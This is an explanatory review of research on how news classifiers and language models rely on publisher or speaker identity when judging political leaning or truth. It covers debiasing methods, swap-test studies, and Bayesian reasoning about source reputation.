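Chun and colleagues infer that the models use the publisher to predict leaning. The probe alone doesn't establish this, because it shows that the models contain information about the publisher, which they may not use. BERT and RoBERTa had also learned a lot about language before they were trained to predict leaning. Probing them before that training would show how much information about the publisher they already contained.

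Leaning also narrows down the publisher, but not enough to explain the results in the table. Someone who knew only an article's leaning could guess the largest publisher with that leaning. The largest publisher in the original collection supplied about 10% of the articles, so with three leanings, such guesses would be right at most 30% of the time, or perhaps 40% after Chun and colleagues' filtering. All six models beat that, so they must represent something about the publisher besides its leaning.

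In a second experiment, Chun and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses these cues. They collected 1,934 cue sentences from articles by the three largest publishers of each leaning, put each sentence at the start of 500 test articles, and checked whether the predicted leaning changed. If a model bases its prediction on the content of a long article, adding a subscription notice should rarely change that prediction.

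BERT's prediction changed 62% of the time on average, and RoBERTa's 57%. However, these averages cover only the most effective sentences, so a typical cue may have had far less effect. Chun and colleagues counted the top half of the whole sentences and templates and the top 5% of the stylistic cues, or about 210 of the 1,934. Townhall had only three whole sentences and templates, so its average is based on one or two of them.

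The effect also varied by publisher. Politico's most effective whole sentences and templates changed BERT's prediction 72% of the time, but those from the Washington Times did so only 15%. Chun and colleagues think frequency explains some of this variation, since one Politico cue appears in about 250 articles and one from The Hill in only about 50.

The stylistic cues are harder to interpret because they seem to be sentences from real articles and, unlike subscription notices, may have had political content. Even for the notices, it would help to know how often adding an unrelated neutral sentence at the start of an article changes the prediction. Even so, some of these models evidently give a few words of boilerplate more weight than the rest of the article.

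### Training a model to ignore the publisher

If researchers can't delete every cue, they can try to train the model not to use them. Baly and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that works against the first. An encoder turns the article into a list of numbers, *z*. One classifier uses *z* to predict the label, and the other uses it to name the publisher. The encoder and the label classifier are trained to minimise:

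Σᵢ [*L*(label)ᵢ − λ*L*(publisher)ᵢ]

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when a classifier does badly on article *i*. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the publisher classifier fails. The publisher classifier still minimises its own loss, so it learns to use any remaining traces of the publisher. λ sets the weight given to hiding the publisher when training the encoder, and Baly and colleagues got their best results with 0.7.

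In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the publisher classifier does this. As *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) explains, the layer passes *z* on unchanged when the network makes a prediction. When the network learns from its errors, the layer reverses the correction coming back from the publisher classifier and multiplies it by λ. With learning rate η, the encoder's settings θ change like this:

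θ ← θ − η(∂*L*(label)/∂θ − λ ∂*L*(publisher)/∂θ)

If a newsletter notice helps the publisher classifier, the reversed correction pushes the encoder to leave less trace of that notice in *z*.

Baly and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 articles from 12 publishers. When the training data included other articles from those publishers, ordinary BERT predicted 79.8% of the leanings correctly. When it didn't, accuracy on the same 1,200 articles fell to 36.8%, which is worse than the 41.7% from always choosing the most common leaning. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 36.8% to 46.2%.

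Another method did better, at 51.4%. Before the main training, Baly and colleagues showed the encoder articles in threes. The first article, *a*, came with an article *p* that had the same leaning but a different publisher, and an article *n* that had the same publisher but a different leaning. The encoder then had to minimise:

max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + ε, 0)

*D* is the distance between two articles' representations, and ε is a margin. The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer to *p* than to *n* by at least ε, so training favors placing articles close together when they share a leaning rather than a publisher.

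Every set of three needs two articles with the same publisher but different leanings, so at least one of them must go against its publisher's label. Only 1,080 articles in the collection do, so the 35,017 sets must have reused them many times. These few exceptions gave the encoder direct evidence that an article's leaning can differ from its publisher's label. ISOT has no such exceptions, so this method couldn't work there.

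Both improvements are promising but uncertain, because Baly and colleagues trained each model only once, and the results on 12 publishers could change considerably with a different set.

### Choosing which sentences to read

Chun and colleagues found that adversarial training wasn't enough and added a sentence selector. The selector scores each sentence on how much it should help predict leaning and, separately, on how much it should help identify the publisher. The leaning classifier sees only the 40% of sentences with the highest leaning scores. The reversed gradient from the publisher classifier also reaches the part of the selector that assigns leaning scores, so sentences that reveal the publisher should get lower leaning scores.

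Unless restricted, the publisher classifier tends to rely on only a few strong cues. The selector therefore hides the 40% of sentences with the highest publisher scores, so the classifier must use other cues in the remaining sentences.

A stricter version adds a penalty that trains the leaning classifier to give all three leanings equal probability for an article if the publisher classifier can predict the publisher with at least 80% confidence from the sentences chosen for the leaning classifier. Chun and colleagues trained these models for a fixed number of passes through the data rather than stopping at the highest test accuracy, because a high score might just mean that the model was good at recognising publishers.

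The new models use the same type of encoder as HAN, so HAN is the natural comparison. The last column averages the rates that Chun and colleagues published for each publisher and type of cue:

| Model | Leaning correct | Publisher correct (probe) | Predictions changed by a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HAN | 83% | 60% | 35% |
| Adversarial training | 62.7% | – | 36% |
| With sentence selector | 67.6% | 45% | 10% |
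| With selector and penalty | 63% | 40% | 11% |

Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by about 20 points and left the average effect of the cues unchanged. It made the model less sensitive to cues from left-leaning publishers and more sensitive to cues from centrist ones such as USA Today, for which the rate for stylistic cues reached 91%. The selector cut the effect of the cues by more than two-thirds, and accuracy was about five points higher than with adversarial training alone. The penalty lowered the probe's score a little further but erased most of that accuracy gain.

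Even the strictest model did not hide the publisher completely. A probe still identified the publisher 40% of the time, well above the roughly 10% accuracy of always guessing the most common one. Some of this leakage is unavoidable because the model has to represent leaning, which helps identify the publisher.

The low rates in the last column may also not generalize, because the test adds only one sentence and the selector is designed to discard sentences like it. A cue spread across the whole article, such as a preference for "Mr.", is harder to discard, and the test provides little evidence of how well the selector handles it.

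### Is the lost accuracy a real loss?

Accuracy fell from around 80% for the ordinary models to between 63% and 68%. An article's label almost always matches its publisher's, so a model can score higher by recognising publishers. Taking away that ability lowers the score even if the model becomes no worse at judging an article's content.

Some of the drop is built into the method. Suppose that every label is simply the publisher's rating, *r*(*s*), where *s* is the publisher. Anything that *z* reveals about the rating is also information about the publisher:

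*I*(*z*; *r*(*s*)) ≤ *I*(*z*; *s*)

*I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If adversarial training worked perfectly, the right-hand side would be zero, so the left-hand side would be too. The model could then do no better than always choosing the most common leaning, which would be right for about 40% of Chun and colleagues' articles. Training the encoder to predict the label therefore conflicts with training it to hide the publisher, and λ only sets the balance between the two.

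A more sensible goal would be for *z* to reveal nothing about the publisher *s* beyond its leaning *r*(*s*), that is, *I*(*z*; *s* | *r*(*s*)) = 0. One could pursue this by training a separate publisher classifier for each leaning. The classifier for right-leaning publishers would have to distinguish Fox News from Townhall, but not from Vox, which has a different leaning.

Another of Baly and colleagues' experiments shows how much information about the publisher helps a classifier predict the labels. They gave a classifier the profile descriptions of each publisher's Twitter followers and nothing from the article. It predicted the leaning of articles from unseen publishers with 62.7% accuracy, well above the 51.4% from their best text-only model. Combining the profiles with the article text raised accuracy to 72.0%. Followers' profiles can't reveal anything about an individual article, but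 they are a good guide to the publisher's leaning, which is nearly always the article's label.

The 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their publisher's offer a better test. If removing the cues makes a model rely more on content, it should do better on these articles than an ordinary model, even though its overall accuracy falls. Chun and colleagues' overall figures can't show this because these articles are such a small share of the data. Because they split the data randomly, their results also don't show whether the selector helps with unfamiliar publishers, where the ordinary models' advantage should mostly disappear.

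Some of the lost performance could have come from useful information in the source cues. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may contain relevant signals and that their model tries to remove them all. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024), a study of biased wording, provides slight evidence of such a loss. When Wessel and Horych removed the names of people, places and organisations from the test sentences, the F1 score of a RoBERTa model fell from 0.82 to 0.79. Publisher ratings can't explain that drop because experts had labelled each sentence individually, although the names may have been another kind of shortcut. Wessel and Horych treat the drop as evidence that the model depends on names when it shouldn't.

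The word "said" is one of the strongest signs of a real article in the ISOT fake-news dataset, partly because Reuters uses it constantly. But attributing claims to someone also gives readers a way to check them, which may be a reason to trust an article whoever published it. A method that removes every trace of Reuters would discard this information about attribution along with the publisher's identity. To separate the two, researchers need true and false articles from the same publisher, and Verma suggests collecting articles that a publisher later corrected or retracted.

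## Do language models change their verdict when the named source changes?

Language models change some verdicts when the named source changes, but how often depends on the source, the model and the question. In the most careful test of fact-checking, a poster's job moved the estimated probability that a claim was false by less than one percentage point. A record of false posts had a much larger effect. Publishers' names often changed how models judged an article's political leaning, which is a different task from judging its truth.

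A classifier trained on one labelled dataset learns about only the publishers in that dataset, so researchers can test it on publishers outside it. But a general-purpose language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about politicians, newspapers and professions. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o correctly identified whether a publisher leaned left or right 99.84% of the time when given only its name, and 63.63% of the time when given only an article's text. Some of these associations are exaggerated. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often placed the American parties' positions further apart than human survey respondents did.

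Swap tests change the named source while keeping the text fixed. Researchers use them instead of a source-disjoint split, which can't remove associations that a model learned before the experiment. If the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, the name must have caused the change.

### A poster's job

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether language models are more likely to call a claim false when the poster has a lower-status job. They took PolitiFact claims from an extended version of LIAR, counted "true" and "mostly true" ratings as true and "false" and "pants on fire" as false, and dropped claims with less clear ratings. They presented each claim as a social-media post from an invented user. They randomly assigned the user's job, age, origin, education, followers and fact-checking record, along with details such as star sign and favourite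 season.

For each post, they read the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers and calculated:

*p* = P("false") / (P("true") + P("false"))

They measured changes in *p* in probits. A probit is a probability converted into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Near 50%, a change of 0.01 probits is about 0.4 percentage points. The "job gap" is the probit of *p* when service workers and manual labourers post a claim, minus the probit when accountants, executives and physicians post the same claim.

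AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether post-training creates this gap. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant, partly by showing it example conversations. The researchers compared models from six families before and after post-training. The gap rose reliably in only two families, by 0.021 probits in Tülu-3 70B and 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, or a little under one percentage point each. Both models had post-training based on Tülu-3, an openly published recipe.

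The best evidence that the post-training recipe matters comes from two models built on the same base, Llama-3.1 70B. Meta's post-training changed the job gap by −0.002, whereas the Tülu-3 recipe changed it by +0.021. Tülu-3 differs less clearly from the other model families, where some gaps rose by as much as 0.012, though these increases were too uncertain to count as effects.

Effects this small must be compared with noise. Training also changed how models responded to details that have no bearing on whether a claim is true. In one model, the response to a favourite-colour emoji moved by 0.029, more than either job effect. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore widened their margins of error to account for the changes they saw with colours, star signs, seasons and pets. The job effect in OLMo-2 still exceeded the wider margin, and it had also appeared in two earlier runs on separate sets of claims.

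### Noticing the job and using it

To find out how the change happened, AlDahoul and Zaki gave OLMo-2 32B minimal pairs, which are posts that were identical except for the poster's job. One post might list a "line cook" and the other a "CPA at a regional firm", with the same age, city and education. On 400 new claims, the base model was slightly more lenient towards the lower-status poster (a gap of −0.009 probits), while the finished model was slightly more suspicious of that poster (+0.014).

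A probe could identify the poster's type of job from the model's internal state almost perfectly at every stage of training, so training had not made the model represent the job more clearly. But the probe could identify the poster's star sign just as well, so the researchers also tested whether the model used this information. They calculated the average difference in internal state between lower-status and higher-status versions of the same poster, then added that difference to the model's internal state at the point where it answers. This moved the base model towards "true" and the finished model towards "false", each by about as much as changing the job itself did. Adding the equivalent difference for star signs had no more effect than adding a random one.

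The reversal appeared after training on example conversations. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations and found no obvious cause. Almost none contained a claim attributed to someone whose job was named.

At every stage, the model gave different final verdicts for the two jobs in about 2% of the pairs. In the base model these differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, and in the finished model they roughly cancelled out. The model's verdicts therefore became more even-handed, although its probabilities had shifted towards suspicion.

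### Seven commercial models

In October 2026 AlDahoul and Zaki ran the minimal pairs, 800 claims in all, on seven commercial models. Six of them don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so the researchers asked for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). The table shows lower-status minus higher-status posters, so a positive number would mean more suspicion of lower-status ones:

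| Model | Difference in rating | 95% interval | Difference in "false" verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 |
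| GPT-4o | −0.024 probits | −0.042 to −0.007 | −0.44 |

None of the seven models gave harsher verdicts when the poster had lower status. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more lenient ones, and its result is the only one that remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

All seven models responded to a record of falsehoods. When the account showed two earlier posts rated false instead of no fact-checking history, the rating rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points in six models. GPT-4o's *p* rose by 0.69 probits, enough to turn a 50% probability into about 75%. The small job effects therefore can't be due to the models ignoring the poster's profile.

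The one-word verdicts are less informative because those from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even when the account had a record of false posts. An unchanged verdict from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the account holder's job has no influence. AlDahoul and Zaki also switched the models' reasoning off or set it low, and an assistant that reasons at length might respond differently.

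### A speaker's gender, and changes due to chance

Another test on LIAR found far more changed verdicts, though chance could account for many of them. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, gave six models 8,243 statements, each with three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Qwen-3 14B, the most stable model, changed its verdict between versions for 9.79% of statements, and Llama-3.2 3B, the least stable, did so for 35.13%. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, usually called the claim "President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves" true when it came from a "Male Judge" and false when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge".

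Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to gender, but they used the models' default settings, which normally choose answers partly at random. If a model answers "false" with probability *p* each time, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a model that is 87% likely to give one answer, two runs will disagree about 23% of the time. Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict in 23.1% to 23.6% of cases whichever two versions were compared, as would be expected if the variation were mostly random. The researchers ran every prompt five times but did not report how often identical prompts produced different verdicts, which would have shown how much of the instability was unrelated to gender.

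Adding a gender word changed GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict more often than switching the gender did. The verdict differed in about 6.5% of cases between the male and female versions, but in more than 10% between the neutral version and either of the others. This may be because phrases like "Male Judge" are unusual.

Random changes in verdict tend to cancel out, so a consistent shift in one direction is better evidence that the named source affects the verdict. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B each labeled statements false about 2.3 percentage points more often when they were attributed to men than to women. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 labeled statements false more often when they were attributed to women, by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no statistically significant difference.

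### Publisher names and political leaning

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the named publisher rather than the named person. Their six main models classified articles by political leaning (left, centre or right), not by truth. The study used 4,500 articles from AllSides and 1,273 from a second collection, and attributed each one in turn to nine publishers, three for each leaning, including the Guardian (left), the BBC (centre) and Breitbart (right).

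They coded left as −1, centre as 0 and right as 1, and measured the shift caused by publisher *o* on article *a* as:

*d*(*o*, *a*) = *f*(*p*, *o*, *a*) − *f*(*p*, no name, *a*)

Here *f* is the model's answer and *p* is the prompt. If a model calls an article centrist with no publisher named and right-leaning with Breitbart named, the shift is +1. A model that ignores publisher names would have a shift of 0 for every publisher.

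All six models tended to shift their answers towards the named publisher's known leaning. GPT-4.1's answers moved least, but usually in the expected direction. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models reacted more than smaller ones.

Invented publisher names also affected the models' verdicts. Park and Kim made some names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Millennial Times", and had GPT-4.1 invent others that sounded left-wing or right-wing. They tested five models with two kinds of left-leaning name and two kinds of right-leaning name, and the average shift was in the expected direction in 19 of the 20 cases. Stored facts about a publisher can't explain this, so the words in a name must have their own effect.

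Verdicts shifted most for near-neutral articles. Park and Kim argue that the text of these articles gives a model less evidence of political leaning, so the model relies more on the named source. This is plausible, but the scale may also contribute, because an article already rated right-leaning can't be rated any further right. They reply that in some models the average rating was almost the same for partisan and neutral articles. However, left-leaning and right-leaning articles can average out to the centre, so similar averages don't rule out an effect of the scale.

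As a remedy, Park and Kim had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the prompt to reduce a score that combines the size of the shifts with how often their direction matches the publisher's leaning. The final prompt told the model to be strictly neutral and to assess signs of bias in the article before answering. Qwen-2.5 72B's score fell from 0.529 to 0.279, and Park and Kim concluded that the model had become insensitive to publishers' names.

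Qwen still appears to have been influenced by publisher names under this prompt. The average size of its shifts fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, while its direction score fell from 0.605 to 0.088. A model that ignored names would score 0.33 for direction, because the formula treats no shift as the right response to a centrist publisher. For Qwen to score 0.088, the centrist names must still have moved its answer noticeably on at least 74% of the articles. The same prompt worked better on Gemma-2 27B, where the average size of the shifts fell from 0.479 to 0.178, even though Gemma's combined score ended up higher than Qwen's.

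In another experiment, Dai and colleagues gave models a question and two articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning publisher and one from a right-leaning publisher, and counted how often they cited each one. GPT-4o gave about 55% of its citations to the left-leaning publisher. Removing the publishers' names reduced this preference and swapping them nearly reversed it, so the names affected the citations more than the articles' content did. Simply telling the models to be unbiased made the preference stronger in nearly every case.

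### When a statement doesn't fit its source

The effect of naming a source can also depend on what the text says. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, some with no author and others with an author such as "a person from France", for a total of 192,000 ratings. These ratings measure agreement rather than truth, and many of the statements are opinions with no correct verdict.

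Without a named author, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, where agreement fell by 6.18 percentage points overall and 24.43 points on international politics. In one example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle.

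The largest effects Germani and Spitale found seem to come from a mismatch between the author and the opinion, though they call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. In cases like these, the model may have answered a different question, such as whether that person would hold that view.

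Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, makes the same point about the Taiwan example and reports a preregistered test that separates the two explanations. Several models rated the strength of fixed political arguments under different names. These are some of the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
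|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Only the national-security argument was rated lower under CODEPINK's name, which suggests that the cause was the poor fit between the group and the argument. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings by about the same amount. The test had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it. Two Claude models showed similar effects, while GPT-4o's were small for every pair of sources tested.

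### Two sources that disagree

Sometimes the source is the only evidence a model has. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or organisation, such as two different dates of birth. Both values were equally plausible, and nothing in the models' training could reveal which was right. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed once each table had a source:

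source preference = P(*A* | both tables with sources) − P(*A* | both tables without sources)

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social-media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The models preferred a civil registry to an anonymous social-media user for a date of birth, which is reasonable. But when Schuster and colleagues showed the user's table twice, the models switched to the user's version, even though the second copy added no evidence. A single table shared by two different users had far less influence than one user's table shown twice. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept most of the model's original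 preferences.

Models that rank broad types of source may still be unable to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site had given a different number, and asked again. The size of the revision barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at revising towards correct numbers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

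Part of the problem is that the models had useful information but made little use of it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site's reliability first, their ratings correlated with the expert-based scores at 0.41. But the size of the models' revisions correlated with those scores at only 0.09, up slightly from 0.03.

### Fact-checks on X

People already ask language models to check posts whose author is visible. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. Both assistants were more likely to rate a post inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account.

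The accounts had posted different things, so this was not a swap test. The pattern matches earlier ratings by professional fact-checkers and by ordinary people, so the posts themselves may explain it. Giving the assistants the same posts under different names would show whether the author's party has any effect of its own.

AlDahoul and Zaki also tested open models, adding "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to the profile attached to 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training shifted the verdicts of Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B against claims with the Republican label, relative to those with the Democratic one, but had the opposite effect on OLMo-2 32B. The results therefore don't suggest a partisan bias that all models share.

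### Does a changed verdict mean a worse one?

Some details about a source give a model better reason to change its verdict than others. An account's record of false posts could be relevant to its next post, although how much it should count depends on how fact-checkers compiled the record. A poster's star sign is irrelevant to any claim. A job might be relevant if it gave the poster special knowledge, but that doesn't explain the result for OLMo-2. Its job gap changed by about the same amount on claims unrelated to health, and in comparisons with accountants or executives rather than physicians.

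AlDahoul and Zaki assigned the records at random, so an account with two false posts was no more likely than any other to be making a false claim. Even a defensible response to the records therefore couldn't have improved accuracy. The experiment shows that the models react to a record, but not whether they react to real records by the right amount.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a less accurate one either. When a true-or-false verdict changes, one of the two answers is right, so:

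change in accuracy = share of verdicts that became right − share that became wrong

Many verdicts can change without affecting accuracy if as many become right as become wrong. In Chalehchaleh and colleagues' test, Llama-3.2 3B gave different verdicts for male and female speakers on 23.6% of statements, but no model's error rates differed by more than 2.81 percentage points between the two groups. The inconsistency can still be unfair to a speaker whose true statement a model labels false.

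Naming the source can raise accuracy, as it did on LIAR for GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. In Dai and colleagues' test of political leaning, adding the publisher's name to the article raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63.63% to 95.06%. But the correct answers in that test came from ratings of the publishers, so the gain doesn't show better judgement of the articles.

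## When is a source's reputation fair evidence about a new claim?

A source's reputation is good evidence about a new claim if the source's record is representative and up to date. Even then, the record shows only how often the source is wrong, so it is better for choosing which claims or websites to examine than for ruling that a particular claim is false.

People who can't check a claim themselves have good reason to consider who made it, and they seem to want software to do the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, and most agreed that a model should revise its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, a view that probability theory supports.

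### Combining the record with the text

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how to combine a source's record with the text of a claim:

P(false | *x*, *s*) / P(true | *x*, *s*) = [P(false | *s*) / P(true | *s*)] × [P(*x* | false, *s*) / P(*x* | true, *s*)]

Here *s* is the source and *x* is the text. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds, before anyone reads the text, that a claim from this source is false. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the text is if the claim is false than if it is true.

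Suppose that a careful source is wrong 10% of the time and a careless one is wrong half the time. Each makes a claim whose wording is five times likelier if the claim is false:

| Source | Prior odds of falsehood | Odds after reading the text | Probability of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Careless | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Someone who ignored the source would have to give both claims the same probability of being false. If the two sources made the same number of claims, that probability would be 68%, which is much too high for the careful source and too low for the careless one. A classifier that labels a claim false when its probability of being false is above 50% would label both claims false, and it would be wrong about 64% of such claims from the careful source.

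The source matters less when the text is strong evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the probabilities would be 92% and 99%. But the weak text-only results on LIAR and LIAR2 suggest that short political statements rarely contain evidence that strong, so the prior odds often strongly affect the answer.

### What the calculation assumes

A source's record is fair evidence only if the claims in it are representative of the claims it will be used to judge. A record made up of doubtful statements selected by a fact-checker may not be. The source's accuracy also has to be consistent across topics and over time. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which covers methods for resolving conflicts between sources, calls this the "source consistency assumption", meaning that a source is equally likely to be right about everything. The assumption fails for a senator who is accurate about farming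 but careless about crime, or a newspaper whose new owner has dismissed the fact-checkers. Separate records for each topic or period would help, but each would contain fewer claims.

The calculation above also assumes that the text is equally strong evidence whoever wrote it. A headline in capital letters might be a sign of falsehood in general, but it is no evidence when the publisher puts every headline in capitals.

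A related mistake is to count the reputation twice. If a text classifier has learned to recognise publishers, its output already reflects their ratings. Multiplying that output by the source's prior odds would make a bad publisher's articles look less reliable than the evidence justifies, and a good publisher's articles more reliable.

When several sources make the same claim, each can add evidence only if the sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one source's report doesn't help us predict another's. Ten websites that copied the same article therefore count as one source.

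A source's failure to report a claim can also be evidence against it. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) measures both how often a source includes true claims and how often it leaves out false ones. If a news agency reports nearly every major earthquake, its silence about a supposed one is a reason for doubt. Silence from a website that covers few earthquakes provides no such evidence, even if everything the site publishes is accurate.

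### Systems that use the source on purpose

In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) built a rumour detector that considers an account's other posts. They first showed that earlier detectors had scored well by recognising news events. For example, the Twitter15 dataset has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. When Wu and Hooi kept all posts about the same event on one side of the split, the best accuracy on a similar dataset, Twitter16, fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. Guessing among the four labels would get about 25%.

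Publisher style aggregation turns the words of an account's posts into vectors and adds or averages them across posts. A convolutional network converts the result into a summary of the account's style, which the detector combines with its representation of the post it is classifying. On unseen events, the best version beat the best earlier model by 19.0 points on the Twitter15 dataset, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME. Some of the gain came from a simpler way of processing posts and their comments. On Twitter15, this change alone scored 48.7%, and adding the account's style raised the score to 61.8%.

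The events in these tests were new, but some of the accounts may also have appeared in the training data. Wu and Hooi did not split the data by account or report how many accounts overlapped. They justify the method by showing that, for most accounts, all posts have the same label, but this is automatically true of any account with only one post. The detector's gains may therefore have come partly from memorizing accounts' labels.

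The small gain on PHEME is further reason to suspect that the detector relies on recognising accounts. PHEME's labellers judged every post separately, whereas Twitter15 and Twitter16 give all posts about an event the same label and include posts collected from verified news accounts. However, PHEME has only nine events, so it may be harder for other reasons. Even if the detector does recognise accounts, it could still help a platform assess new rumours from accounts the platform already knows.

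*Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) used the records of individual authors to classify 406 articles, about half of them fake. A classifier with three source features (the number of authors and how many true and fake articles they had previously written) had an F1 score of 0.77. A classifier with 23 text features, such as length, tone and readability, scored 0.68, and one with all 26 features scored 0.80.

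Of the 69 authors with at least two dated articles, 58 (84%) had written only true ones or only fake ones. But 150 of the 237 authors appeared only once, so their history could not have helped. The number of authors may have contributed much of the score, since true articles had about two authors on average and fake ones had 0.66. Sitaula and colleagues don't report how well the history worked without the author count.

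*Joint Estimation of User And Publisher Credibility for Fake News Detection* (Chowdhury, Srinivasan and Getoor, 2020) uses the method closest to Bayes' rule. It starts with Media Bias/Fact Check's score for a publisher and adjusts it as labelled articles come in. The website Opposing Views, for example, had a rating well below its share of true articles in the data, so the method raised its score.

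With publisher scores alone, the method correctly classified 87.5% of a set of PolitiFact articles, compared with 85.2% for a logistic regression on the text. Adding scores for the Twitter users who shared each article raised accuracy to 91.3%. These figures are averages over 30 random splits of only 240 articles, so the two-point lead of publisher scores over the text model is weak evidence. The same publishers could also appear in both the training and test data.

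Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, rated whole publishers instead of articles. They put 18 questions about each publisher to GPT-3.5, including questions about its position on gun control and the credibility of its reporting. They then trained a simple classifier on the answers to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated the publisher's factual reporting high, mixed or low. The dataset covered 4,192 publishers. The classifier was right for 80.6% of the publishers in the test set, compared with 57.1% for always answering "high".

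Llama 3 70B scored 68%, 13 points below the classifier, when Mujahid and colleagues gave it summaries of a publisher's articles and asked it to rate the publisher directly. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the published figures imply that Llama was tested separately, on about 100 publishers split almost evenly among the three ratings. The classifier did best on "high" publishers, which dominated its own test, so on a similarly balanced test its score would probably fall to about 74% and its lead to about 6 points.

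The classifier made more errors on less popular publishers and on those outside the United States. This limits its usefulness, because well-known American publishers usually have ratings already. Some of the ratings may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

### Judging sources and judging articles

A publisher's rating is the right label for Mujahid and colleagues' task because the question is about the publisher. The same rating can be wrong about a single article, as it was for the Daily Mail's report on Roy Moore, but labeling articles by publisher takes much less work than checking each one. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) calls this approach efficient, though it may seem arbitrary. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026), which has ratings for 2,550 publishers and puts no publisher in both the training and test data, also gives efficiency as a reason to rate publishers.

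Some decisions, such as whether X should recommend a new tweet, can't wait for an article-level verdict. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* therefore relies on publisher ratings, but only 2.2% of the study's 40.3 million tweets could be labeled this way. In a simulation, the researchers used these labels to compare how much exposure different ranking formulas gave to reliable and unreliable publishers. Their proposed formula doesn't use the publisher's rating and holds a tweet back unless it is likely to attract enough replies and quotes. A true tweet that links to an unreliable publisher is still labeled low-credibility, but this matters less when comparing group averages than when judging that tweet.

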